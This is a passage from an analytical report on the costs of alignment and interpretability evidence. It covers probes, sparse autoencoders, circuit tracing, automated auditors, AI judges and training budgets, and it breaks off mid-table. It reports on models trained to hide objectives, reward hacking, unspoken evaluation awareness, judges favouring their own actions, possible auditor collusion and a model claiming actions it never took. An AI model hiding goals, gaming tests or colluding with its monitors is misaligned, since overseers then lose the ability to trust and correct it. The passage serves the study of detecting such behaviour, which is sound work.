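Suppose a study uses 2,000 records of 10,000 tokens each. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so a model with 9 billion parameters would process all the records in about 12 minutes on one H100 GPU, which would cost 50 cents. A model with a trillion parameters would need 22 GPU-hours, which would cost $56. Labelling the records at three minutes each would take 100 hours and cost $10,000, regardless of the model's size.

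The main risk is that the probe learns the wrong thing. If the test records are all shorter than the real ones, it may detect length instead. Researchers should therefore check it on test and real records that match in length and subject, which adds to the labelling work.

### Dictionaries of features

Researchers don't have to decide in advance what a dictionary should look for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training minimises

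loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × number of active features

where a larger λ forces the network to use fewer features at once. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active to work out what it stands for.

The best-documented costs come from an early example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, for which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. These covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Judging by the reported speed, one autoencoder with 131,000 features took about a day to train on eight of Google's older chips. The full set used about 20 pebibytes of storage and over 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3. *Gemma Scope* puts that computing at about 15% of what it took to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

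Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The 9-billion-parameter version was trained on 8 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), so 15% of its training took about 6.5 × 10²² operations. On H100s at half their top speed, that would take about 36,000 GPU-hours and cost $90,000 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

Storage could cost more than computing. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, renting 20 PiB would cost about $450,000 a month. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and expected this to hold in general, but it may not hold for someone who rents storage. The activations from one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 TiB, which would cost $2,200 a month to store,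 whereas running the text through the model again would cost about $200. It is therefore worth comparing the two prices before copying Google's set-up.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, roughly five times as much as the previous release. The computing needed to train the models that each release covered in full rose about sevenfold, based on the token counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Storage therefore grew more slowly than training, but storage is only part of the cost of an interpretability study.

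People can't interpret a whole dictionary by hand. The first Gemma Scope release contained more than 30 million features, and interpreting them at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or $50 million at $100 an hour. Developers therefore use AI to draft and score the explanations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from the first release that researchers do not agree on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. Without one, developers can estimate how many features a budget will buy but not how much evidence those features will provide.

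### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing aims to explain how a model reached a particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method.

1. *Build a replacement.* Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features each read from one layer and help to reproduce the computations of that layer and later ones.
2. *Correct it for one prompt.* They add error terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model.
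3. *Draw a graph.* Software calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links.
4. *Prune it.* The default settings remove about 90% of the features in the graph and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Tens of thousands of links often remain.
5. *Interpret it.* An analyst groups and names the features, then proposes an account of what happened.
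6. *Test the account.* The analyst strengthens or suppresses features in the real model and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

The testing matters because the replacement may not work the way the model does. Before the correction in step 2, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. The graph also leaves out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to.

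Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. The companion research paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The labour cost is therefore

cost per satisfying account = hours per prompt × hourly pay / share of prompts that yield one

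At three hours and $150 an hour, this comes to $1,800. A budget that ignored the unsuccessful prompts would allow only $450.

This method is far too slow to trace long agentic runs in full. At three hours per 50 words, and assuming effort grows in proportion to length, tracing the 4-million-token record of the 40-hour task priced earlier would take about 180,000 hours, compared with 200 hours to read it. Analysts can trace a few decisions from such a run, but they first have to know which ones matter.

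Training the replacement takes little GPU time for small models. The table gives times on H100 GPUs, including measurements from *fmxcoders* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026) and estimates by Ameisen and colleagues (2025). A crosscoder is a related dictionary that spans several layers.

| Tool | Model studied | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, measured | GPT-2 Small | 12 | $30 |
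| Crosscoder, measured | Gemma 2 2B | 42 | $105 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, measured | GPT-2 | 41 | $101 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, measured | Llama 3.2 1B | 141 | $352 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, estimated | Gemma 2 2B | 210 | $525 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, estimated | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $9,610 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 18, although the larger model has only about 3.5 times as many parameters. A simple formula accounts for the difference:

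operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × (layers + 3) / 2

The larger model is about 1.6 times as wide as the smaller one and has about 1.6 times as many layers. Its tool processes three times as much text and has 2.5 times as many features. But the tool's cost rises only slightly as a share of the model's training cost, from about 1.2% for the smaller model to 1.6% for the larger.

The formula assumes efficient hardware use, so real runs can take far more GPU time than it predicts. The Llama run took 141 GPU-hours, compared with a predicted 21 or so. Trial runs add to the total. All the experiments in *fmxcoders* together took about 1,500 GPU-hours, enough for 36 runs on the paper's largest model.

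Interpretability studies cost more and are harder to engineer for larger models. Anthropic's largest run on Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens, and its transcoders for that model had up to 30 million features. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, that run would take about 123,000 GPU-hours and cost $307,000. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping inactive features, so that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

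### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps an auditor by planting a fault in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

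Three of the four teams found the behaviour they were looking for. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. The labour in such an exercise is affordable. Four people working three eight-hour days would put in 96 hours, which would cost $14,400 at $150 an hour.

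The result is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues partly separated the effect of interpretability from that of the training data in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They gave AI agents a newer interpretability tool, and the agents could find the cause of the same model's misalignment without its training data.

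Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results in a larger comparison, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and one technique that altered activations to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

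The agent in this comparison was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and its autoencoder tool covered only one layer and 50 generic prompts. A skilled person might get more out of the same autoencoder. Still, a cheaper search that uses only the studied model's answers might find the same fault, so it is worth trying before paying for an autoencoder.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers now use interpretability methods before releasing a model and report some of the results in its system card, which describes the model and its tests. In 2026, these methods contributed to at least three kinds of finding about Anthropic's models.

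Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with a natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model describes an activation in words and a shortened copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team followed this lead and confirmed it by finding training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

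Anthropic also used a dictionary to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one middle layer of one version of the model. According to *Section 4b* of the notes, an automated system used the autoencoder's features to look for reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness in samples of training transcripts. Covering one layer avoids most of the cost of a suite like Google's, but could miss features that are clearer in other layers.

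Evidence of unspoken evaluation awareness depends most heavily on interpretability. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in its text. Nobody can check such a figure directly, because the model's beliefs are not observable. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their tool indirectly. They found that it detected more awareness in tests than in real use, and less after they made a test more realistic. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of awareness to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

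Anthropic has published much more about these findings than about the staff and time they required, so their cost is hard to estimate. Someone judging a similar claim should ask how many prompts the analysts examined, how many gave no clear result, how many hours the analysts spent, and whether they trained the tool on the released model or an earlier version.

Tools that describe activations in words are easier to use, but they can be expensive. At 150 tokens per description and $20 per million tokens, describing every token of the 4-million-token record would cost $12,000, compared with $292 for the run itself. The descriptions can also contain false details, so analysts have to confirm important findings in another way.

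### Whether tools make each finding cheaper

Ameisen and colleagues argue that the cost of training a transcoder is spread over all the later work that uses it. Researchers can also reuse software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open models, so other researchers don't have to write their own. But each new model has different activations, so it needs a new or adapted dictionary, and analysts have to check again that the features mean what they seem to mean.

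Both effects fit in one formula:

cost per finding = total cost of tools / number of findings + analysis + checking

Suppose a tool costs $307,000 and each finding costs $1,800 to analyze, as above, and $600 to check (four hours of work). With 20 findings, each costs about $17,800 in total. With 200 findings, each costs about $3,900. If those 200 findings are spread over four models and each model needs its own tool, the cost per finding rises to about $8,500. If the first tool can be adapted to each later model for a tenth of its original price, the cost per finding is about $4,400. However often the tool is used, each finding will cost at least $2,400 unless analysis or checking gets cheaper.

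The claim that findings get cheaper seems right for one model and its close variants. McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base versions of Gemma 3 and adapted them for the chat versions, instead of training new ones from scratch. But a chat version differs from its base model much less than a new generation differs from the last, and Google trained a new suite of dictionaries for the new generation.

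Checks of whether the tools work may carry over to new models even less well than the tools do. The AuditBench models of each size all started from the same base model, but the usefulness of the interpretability tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, and used a milder method of teaching it not to confess, the tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a tool which exposed a fault in last year's model will expose one in this year's. It can plant a known fault in a copy of the new model and see whether its analysts find it, but it has to pay for this test again with each generation.

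## Ways to gather evidence more cheaply, and their limits

Testers can save money by running smaller tests, handing work to AI systems, reusing other people's results or waiting for prices to fall. Each method loses some information, and how much that matters depends on the claim the evidence has to support.

### Smaller tests

The largest savings are on question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model answers each question once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes several. HELM, a suite of benchmarks that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut a set of 14,000 exam-style questions to 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

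Such large cuts are possible because many of the questions overlap. A model that solves one algebra problem will probably solve similar ones. tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A small set of well-chosen questions is enough to estimate a model's ability.

Agent benchmarks shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 when researchers keep just the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. These benchmarks also start with fewer tasks. One popular set of command-line tasks has 89, so it could not be cut a hundredfold. Each remaining task still needs a full run, and its result depends partly on chance. Benchmarks that require training new models hardly shrink at all.

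All of these methods preserve the ranking of models, which is much easier than putting a limit on the rate of a rare failure. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 60%, 100 questions will nearly always rank them correctly. But if one agent deletes its operators' logs once in 1,000 runs and another does so once in 100,000, a test of 100 tasks will probably find no deletions by either. When a test of 3,000 tasks finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Cutting the test to 857 tasks raises that limit to 0.35%, and cutting it to 30 raises it to about 10%.

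Choosing tasks by their past results creates another problem for alignment evidence. The equivalent filter would drop every task on which earlier models always behaved well, even though a new model might misbehave on any of them.

### Stopping runs early

Testers can also shorten each run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's actions so far to predict whether it will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the next 22 steps testing without changing the source code again.

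Two small classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, were trained on more than 21,000 past runs across three benchmarks. They use signs such as repeated edits, error messages and the time since the last test. The classifiers cost almost nothing to run, whereas asking a language model for a prediction at every step would use up much of the saving.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those outcomes correctly. It saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. One pass through this benchmark costs $715 to $935 with recent models, so the method saves roughly $200 to $300 per pass. On the command-line benchmark, it saved 25% of steps when the model was new to the classifiers, but only 18% when the scaffold was new.

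Predicting the outcomes of stopped runs works well enough for measuring average success, but poorly for measuring rare misbehaviour. If 5% of those predictions are wrong, the tester mislabels about 1.7% of all runs, which is 17 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A classifier trained to predict misbehaviour would also have few examples to learn from, since 21,000 runs would contain only about 21 failures at that rate.

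On two of the three benchmarks, nearly all the savings also came from stopping runs that looked certain to fail. A tester looking for misbehaviour should let those runs continue.

### How an automated auditor works

AI systems can replace much of the human work in testing. A widely used example is Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5.

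1. *Write a seed.* A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One seed tells the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the model supports the user's destructive plans.
2. *Build the scenario.* An AI model called the auditor writes the target model's instructions, invents tools for it and sends it messages.
3. *Play it out.* When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor gets 30 turns by default, and it can go back and try another approach.
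4. *Score it.* A second AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and rates it on more than 35 scales, such as deception of the user.
5. *Review it.* Researchers read the transcripts that stand out and revise the seeds.

The auditor invents the environment as it goes, so nobody has to build one or rent machines for it. But 30 turns is far fewer than the 2,000 steps in the 40-hour task priced earlier, so the audit provides little evidence about how an agent behaves after a day of work.

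Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges from three companies scored each transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of an ordinary Petri audit, before judging, at $0.83 to $1.53, depending on the target. At those prices, 362 audits would cost $300 to $550. The paper also estimates that scoring all of its roughly 7,300 main transcripts with two strong judges cost $9,000 to $17,000, or $1.20 to $2.30 per transcript. Judging 362 transcripts at that rate would add $450 to $850, which is more than half of the resulting total of about $750 to $1,400 per model.

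If each transcript were 20,000 tokens long, a person would need about 362 hours to read them all, at a cost of $36,200 at $100 an hour. This is the main argument for automated auditing. Anthropic says there are far more behaviours to test than researchers could test by hand, and that Petri lets them check an idea in minutes. Automated auditing can also produce more evidence by using more computing instead of more staff. Ten times as many audits would cost at most $14,000, while ten times as much reading would need ten times as many readers.

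AI can also make tests cheaper to maintain. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI system that checks tasks for faults at about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. That is a small price given that METR had to remove or redefine about a third of its original tasks within a year.

### Whether the AI judges can be trusted

To test the judges, Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for signs that the target knew it was in a test. For most of the ratings, this person did not know which model had produced the transcript or which judge had given which score. The averaged scores of the two best judges correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings and differed from them by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Scores from an older model, GPT-5.4, correlated at only 0.16 when it scored all the scales at once,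 and 0.25 when it scored one at a time.

The person rated only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so this check would have missed any sign that every judge missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had no human ratings to compare with the judges' scores for misaligned behaviour.

AI judges do better when they have something definite to check. In *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistant agents, three experts reviewed an AI judge's decisions on 120 runs and disagreed with it on 2.66% of checklist items. It is easier to check whether an agent booked the right flight than whether it meant to mislead someone, so this figure shouldn't be used to budget for detecting deception.

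A weak judge can cost more than it saves. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared judges of different sizes on Norwegian safety scenarios. The smallest judge rated 44% of the failures that a frontier model considered severe as minor or harmless, while two larger judges each did so about 10% of the time. If a test needed 3,000 runs with a perfect grader, the same error rates would raise that to about 5,360 runs with the smallest judge and about 3,330 with a larger one. At $90 a run, using the smallest judge instead of the larger one would add about $182,000.

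Using several AI judges reduces random errors but not the errors they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with how the model described itself, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. Averaging the judges' ratings doesn't remove this bias, so in alignment testing a model that describes itself as honest might get better marks for honesty than its behaviour deserves.

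Researchers agree less about whether judges favour models like themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors were more lenient towards actions presented as their own, especially incorrect code and harmful computer use. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own model family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate favouritism from quality, since a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. The bias is probably real in some settings, but its size is uncertain. Using judges from other developers is a cheap precaution, but it would not fix the bias that judges share, so people still have to read a random sample of the judged outputs.

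That sample should include transcripts that no judge flagged. If people read 300 of them and find no misbehaviour, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged transcripts contain any. Reading them at one hour each costs $30,000, over 20 times as much as the audits. The tester can spread that cost over several models, but only while the judges stay the same and the new models' misbehaviour is no harder to spot.

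### Whether the auditor would find a fault

A good judge is little help if the auditor never provokes the misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator summaries of Petri transcripts for each of their models with planted behaviours. It identified the behaviour in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 35.5% using ordinary conversation alone. Results varied widely by behaviour. With the summaries, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The study used the first version of Petri with its default seeds, which weren't designed to cover every kind of behaviour.

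At success rates like these, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that an investigator finds such goals 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to 6.7%. With the best tool in that study, which succeeded in 58% of attempts, it would fall to 4.5%. Repeating the audit helps less than it would if each attempt were independent, because an investigator that misses a hidden goal once may miss it again for the same reason.

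The choice of auditor also depends on the purpose of the test. Gautam and colleagues found that a weak auditor put too little pressure on the models, while a very strong one pushed even the safer models' scores towards the bottom of the scale, which hid the differences between them. A strong auditor is therefore better for finding failures, while one closer to the models' level is better for comparing models.

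Simulated scenarios may also look like tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026) showed models a Petri transcript alongside a real one and asked which was more realistic. The models chose the Petri transcript 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. When the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with, the figure rose to 32.8%.

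Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computing to make audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor wrote several versions of its next action, a copy of the target model criticised them, and the most realistic version was used. By a similar measure, realism rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. An audit then cost $19 to $34, or 18 to 29 times as much as before, so 362 audits would cost about $7,000 to $12,200. Those prices assume efficient caching. In practice, a badly placed cache marker roughly doubled the cost for Sonnet 4.6, to $38 per audit, so it is worth checking the cache settings in a pilot.

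The extra realism raised scores for concerning behaviour for three of the four targets and lowered them for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, more often reported actions it had not performed. The audits also drifted further from their seeds, especially with GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer audits with more attempts, they found more concerning behaviour, but the transcripts were less realistic.

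Ahlqvist and colleagues' method also gives the target model some influence over its own test, since a copy of the model criticises and selects the auditor's actions. They saw no signs of collusion, but they did not investigate it. For now, they expect that testers could discover any collusion.

### Sharing records

Several groups often pay for the same test. The EvalEval article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each running the same models on the same benchmarks. Most publish only a score, so the next group can't reuse the runs. If all four want one agent's results on PaperBench, they spend $38,000 in total. If the first group publishes its full records, the others can spend their combined $28,500 on three new variations of the test.

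The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a shared format for evaluation records and software that converts results from common testing tools into it. A useful record includes the scaffold, the exact instructions and the output of each run, because a score alone doesn't show what the agent did. According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods of shrinking tests combined. That seems optimistic for new models, which have no records to share until somebody pays for the first runs.

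Full records are more valuable for alignment than for capability, since a later reader can search them for behaviour that the first tester wasn't looking for. But sharing them saves only the cost of the runs. In the earlier example of 250 runs of a 40-hour task, a second group would save $73,000 but still need $50,000 to read 1% of each record.

Besides shortening a test's useful life, sharing can expose private material. Ahlqvist et al., for instance, could not release real coding sessions that coworkers had donated for internal use. Also, if everyone relies on one set of runs, an error in those runs affects everyone's conclusions. An outside evaluator that wants to check a developer's results should therefore repeat at least a random sample of the runs.

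### Waiting for prices to fall

In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier pointed out that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, in a year's time, a test that needs $270,000 of model use today would cost $300 to $30,000. Gundlach and colleagues more recently estimated a factor of 5 to 10, which would bring the cost down to $27,000 to $54,000.

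The drawback of waiting is that tests are most expensive when their warning is most useful. When a new capability first appears, few people can afford to use it heavily, and testing it thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year. Soon afterwards, the capability becomes cheap and widely available. Cottier argues that without the expensive early tests, the effects of that wider access may be hard to foresee.

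Waiting for prices to fall saves less on alignment evidence than on capability evidence. Prices fall mostly because newer, cheaper models match an older model's performance, but these models may behave differently. To test the older model's alignment, the tester still has to run that model while it remains available, at whatever price its developer charges. The savings therefore come mainly from cheaper models that act as judges and auditors.

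### Choosing by the kind of claim

Before choosing how to cut costs, a tester should write down the claim and ask whether one missed case could make it false. If a missed case couldn't, as with a comparison of average scores, using fewer tasks or shorter runs is fairly safe. If it could, the tester should keep the full number and length of runs and look for cheaper ways to grade and read them.

A single example is enough to prove that a model does misbehave, provided that a person has checked it. It doesn't matter how cheaply the tester found the example.

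| Claim | Suitable savings | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B | Fewer tasks, early stopping, shared records | Changing the judge or auditor between models |
| The model sometimes misbehaves in this way | AI auditors and judges, with a person checking each finding | Stopping hopeless runs early |
| The model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | An AI judge with a known miss rate, shared records of the same model and scaffold | Fewer tasks, early stopping, testing a cheaper model |
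| The model has no hidden goal | AI investigators that have found planted goals in similar models | Relying on a clean audit alone |
| Cheap models will soon have a dangerous capability | Cheaper graders | Waiting |

Suppose a developer wants to compare a new model's coding with its predecessor's, search for new kinds of misbehaviour and show that a particular serious failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. Without cost-saving methods, it spends $760 on a full coding benchmark, $550 on 362 audits, $36,200 on having people read the transcripts and $270,000 on 3,000 long runs, for a total of about $307,500. With them, it cuts the benchmark to about $220, pays up to $1,400 for the audits and AI judges, and has people read only the 50 worst transcripts for $5,000. The total is still about $276,600, only 10% less, because the 3,000 runs still cost $270,000.

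## Comparing the evidence bill with training budgets

A developer that wants to rule out rare misbehaviour has to pay for thousands of long runs, even after saving money on graders and readers. Whether that expense is large depends on which training cost figure the developer compares it with, and one company's figures can differ tenfold.

### One programme, two percentages

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A $50 million evidence programme would have equalled 10% of the spending on those runs, but 1% of the spending on research compute.

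Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. There also, less than half of that spending went to final training runs.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Final training runs | $50 million as a share of research compute | $50 million as a share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $500 million (9.6%) | 1% | 10% |
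| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | 23% | 188% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | 35% | 157% |

A smaller budget doesn't make a test cheaper. If every developer had to spend, say, 1% of its research compute on evidence, OpenAI would spend $50 million and MiniMax $1.4 million. MiniMax's models may be cheaper to run, but probably not 35 times cheaper.

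The figures for final runs are rough. For most models, Denain and Wu converted an estimate of the operations used in training into dollars:

cost = operations / (GPU's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million on GPUs that have a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, operate at 25% of that speed, and cost $2 an hour each. The same run costs $56 million at 15% of top speed and $3 an hour, and $12 million at 35% and $1.50 an hour.

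GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's $500 million. Epoch AI estimated its training cost from the size of the computing cluster (40,000 to 100,000 GPUs), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per GPU ($1.50 to $3). Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million. The estimate runs from $130 million if every value is low to $1.2 billion if every value is high.

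The $5 billion also depends on how Epoch AI interpreted press reports about OpenAI's spending. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion for research. If the period were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would drop to about 8%.

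An evidence bill includes pay for the people who build tests and read records, but a figure for research compute excludes researchers' pay. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and a few other important models. If staff made up 40% of OpenAI's development costs, $5 billion of computing would imply a total of about $8.3 billion, and the $50 million programme would be 0.6% of that total.

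More recent accounts give still larger totals for comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. About $19 billion of that went to research and development, according to 周 (2026) in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. $50 million is about a quarter of one percent of that research and development spending. The percentage a company is said to spend on safety therefore depends on which total is used.

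### How fast training budgets grow

The older growth figures describe final training runs. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval: 2.0 to 3.1). When they priced the same runs at cloud rental rates, the estimates were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year.

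Current figures cover whole companies and are rising faster. As of November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These totals include the computing used to serve customers, so they can't be used as a measure of research compute without a correction. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so research made up about 60% of the total. If the total then grew fourfold in a year while the research share fell to 40%, spending on research compute would grow only about 2.7 times.

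Prices also distort the totals. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $9.9 billion in the third. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter amount went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to the company's stock-market filing (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Assuming a 50% premium, about $1.7 billion of the quarter's spending bought no extra computing. Measuring capacity in electrical power avoids this problem. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it tripled in physical terms too.

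Growth of this kind looks secure for about another year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, while its compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Continued growth after that is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year worldwide since 2024, so a developer growing fourfold a year has to keep taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI notes that yearly investment in the industry is already close to $1 trillion, which limits how much faster the supply can grow.

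### A bill for one flagship model

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its new model commits one kind of serious misbehaviour in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of 40-hour tasks. The low and high cases below support this claim under different assumptions. Most of the unit costs are invented figures from earlier sections, so the totals illustrate the method and are not measurements.

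The low case uses the earlier price of $292 per run, based on the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra. The high case doubles the token prices, because Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million, according to the software blogger Simon Willison. This raises the cost of a run to $514.

1. *Runs.* The rule of three calls for 3,000 clean runs.
2. *Repeats and corrections.* The tester runs each task ten times. In the low case, repeats of a task resemble one another only slightly (a correlation of 0.05), the grader misses nothing and the model never recognises a test, so the total is 4,350 runs. In the high case, the correlation is 0.2, the grader catches 80% of failures and the model recognises half of its tests. The total is then 21,000 runs.
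3. *New tasks.* Ten runs per task means 435 tasks in the low case and 2,100 in the high one. Each takes 235 hours of work at $100 an hour: 90 for design and the test environment, 35 for scoring rules, 80 for two human attempts of which one succeeds, and 30 for finding shortcuts. With ten pilot runs, a task costs $26,420 or $28,640.
4. *Red-teaming.* Experts at $150 an hour search for 840 hours without finding a failure. They do this for one kind of failure in the low case and for ten in the high case.
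5. *Reading.* People read 1% of each record, which takes two hours and costs $200.
6. *Interpretability.* The low case pays for one probe at $10,000 and 20 findings at $2,400 each. The high case pays for 200 findings and a new dictionary at $3.07 million, ten times the earlier estimate for a smaller model.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| First 3,000 runs | $0.88 million | $1.54 million |
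| Repeats and corrections | $0.39 million | $9.25 million |
| New tasks | $11.49 million | $60.14 million |
| Red-teaming | $0.13 million | $1.26 million |
| Reading | $0.87 million | $4.20 million |
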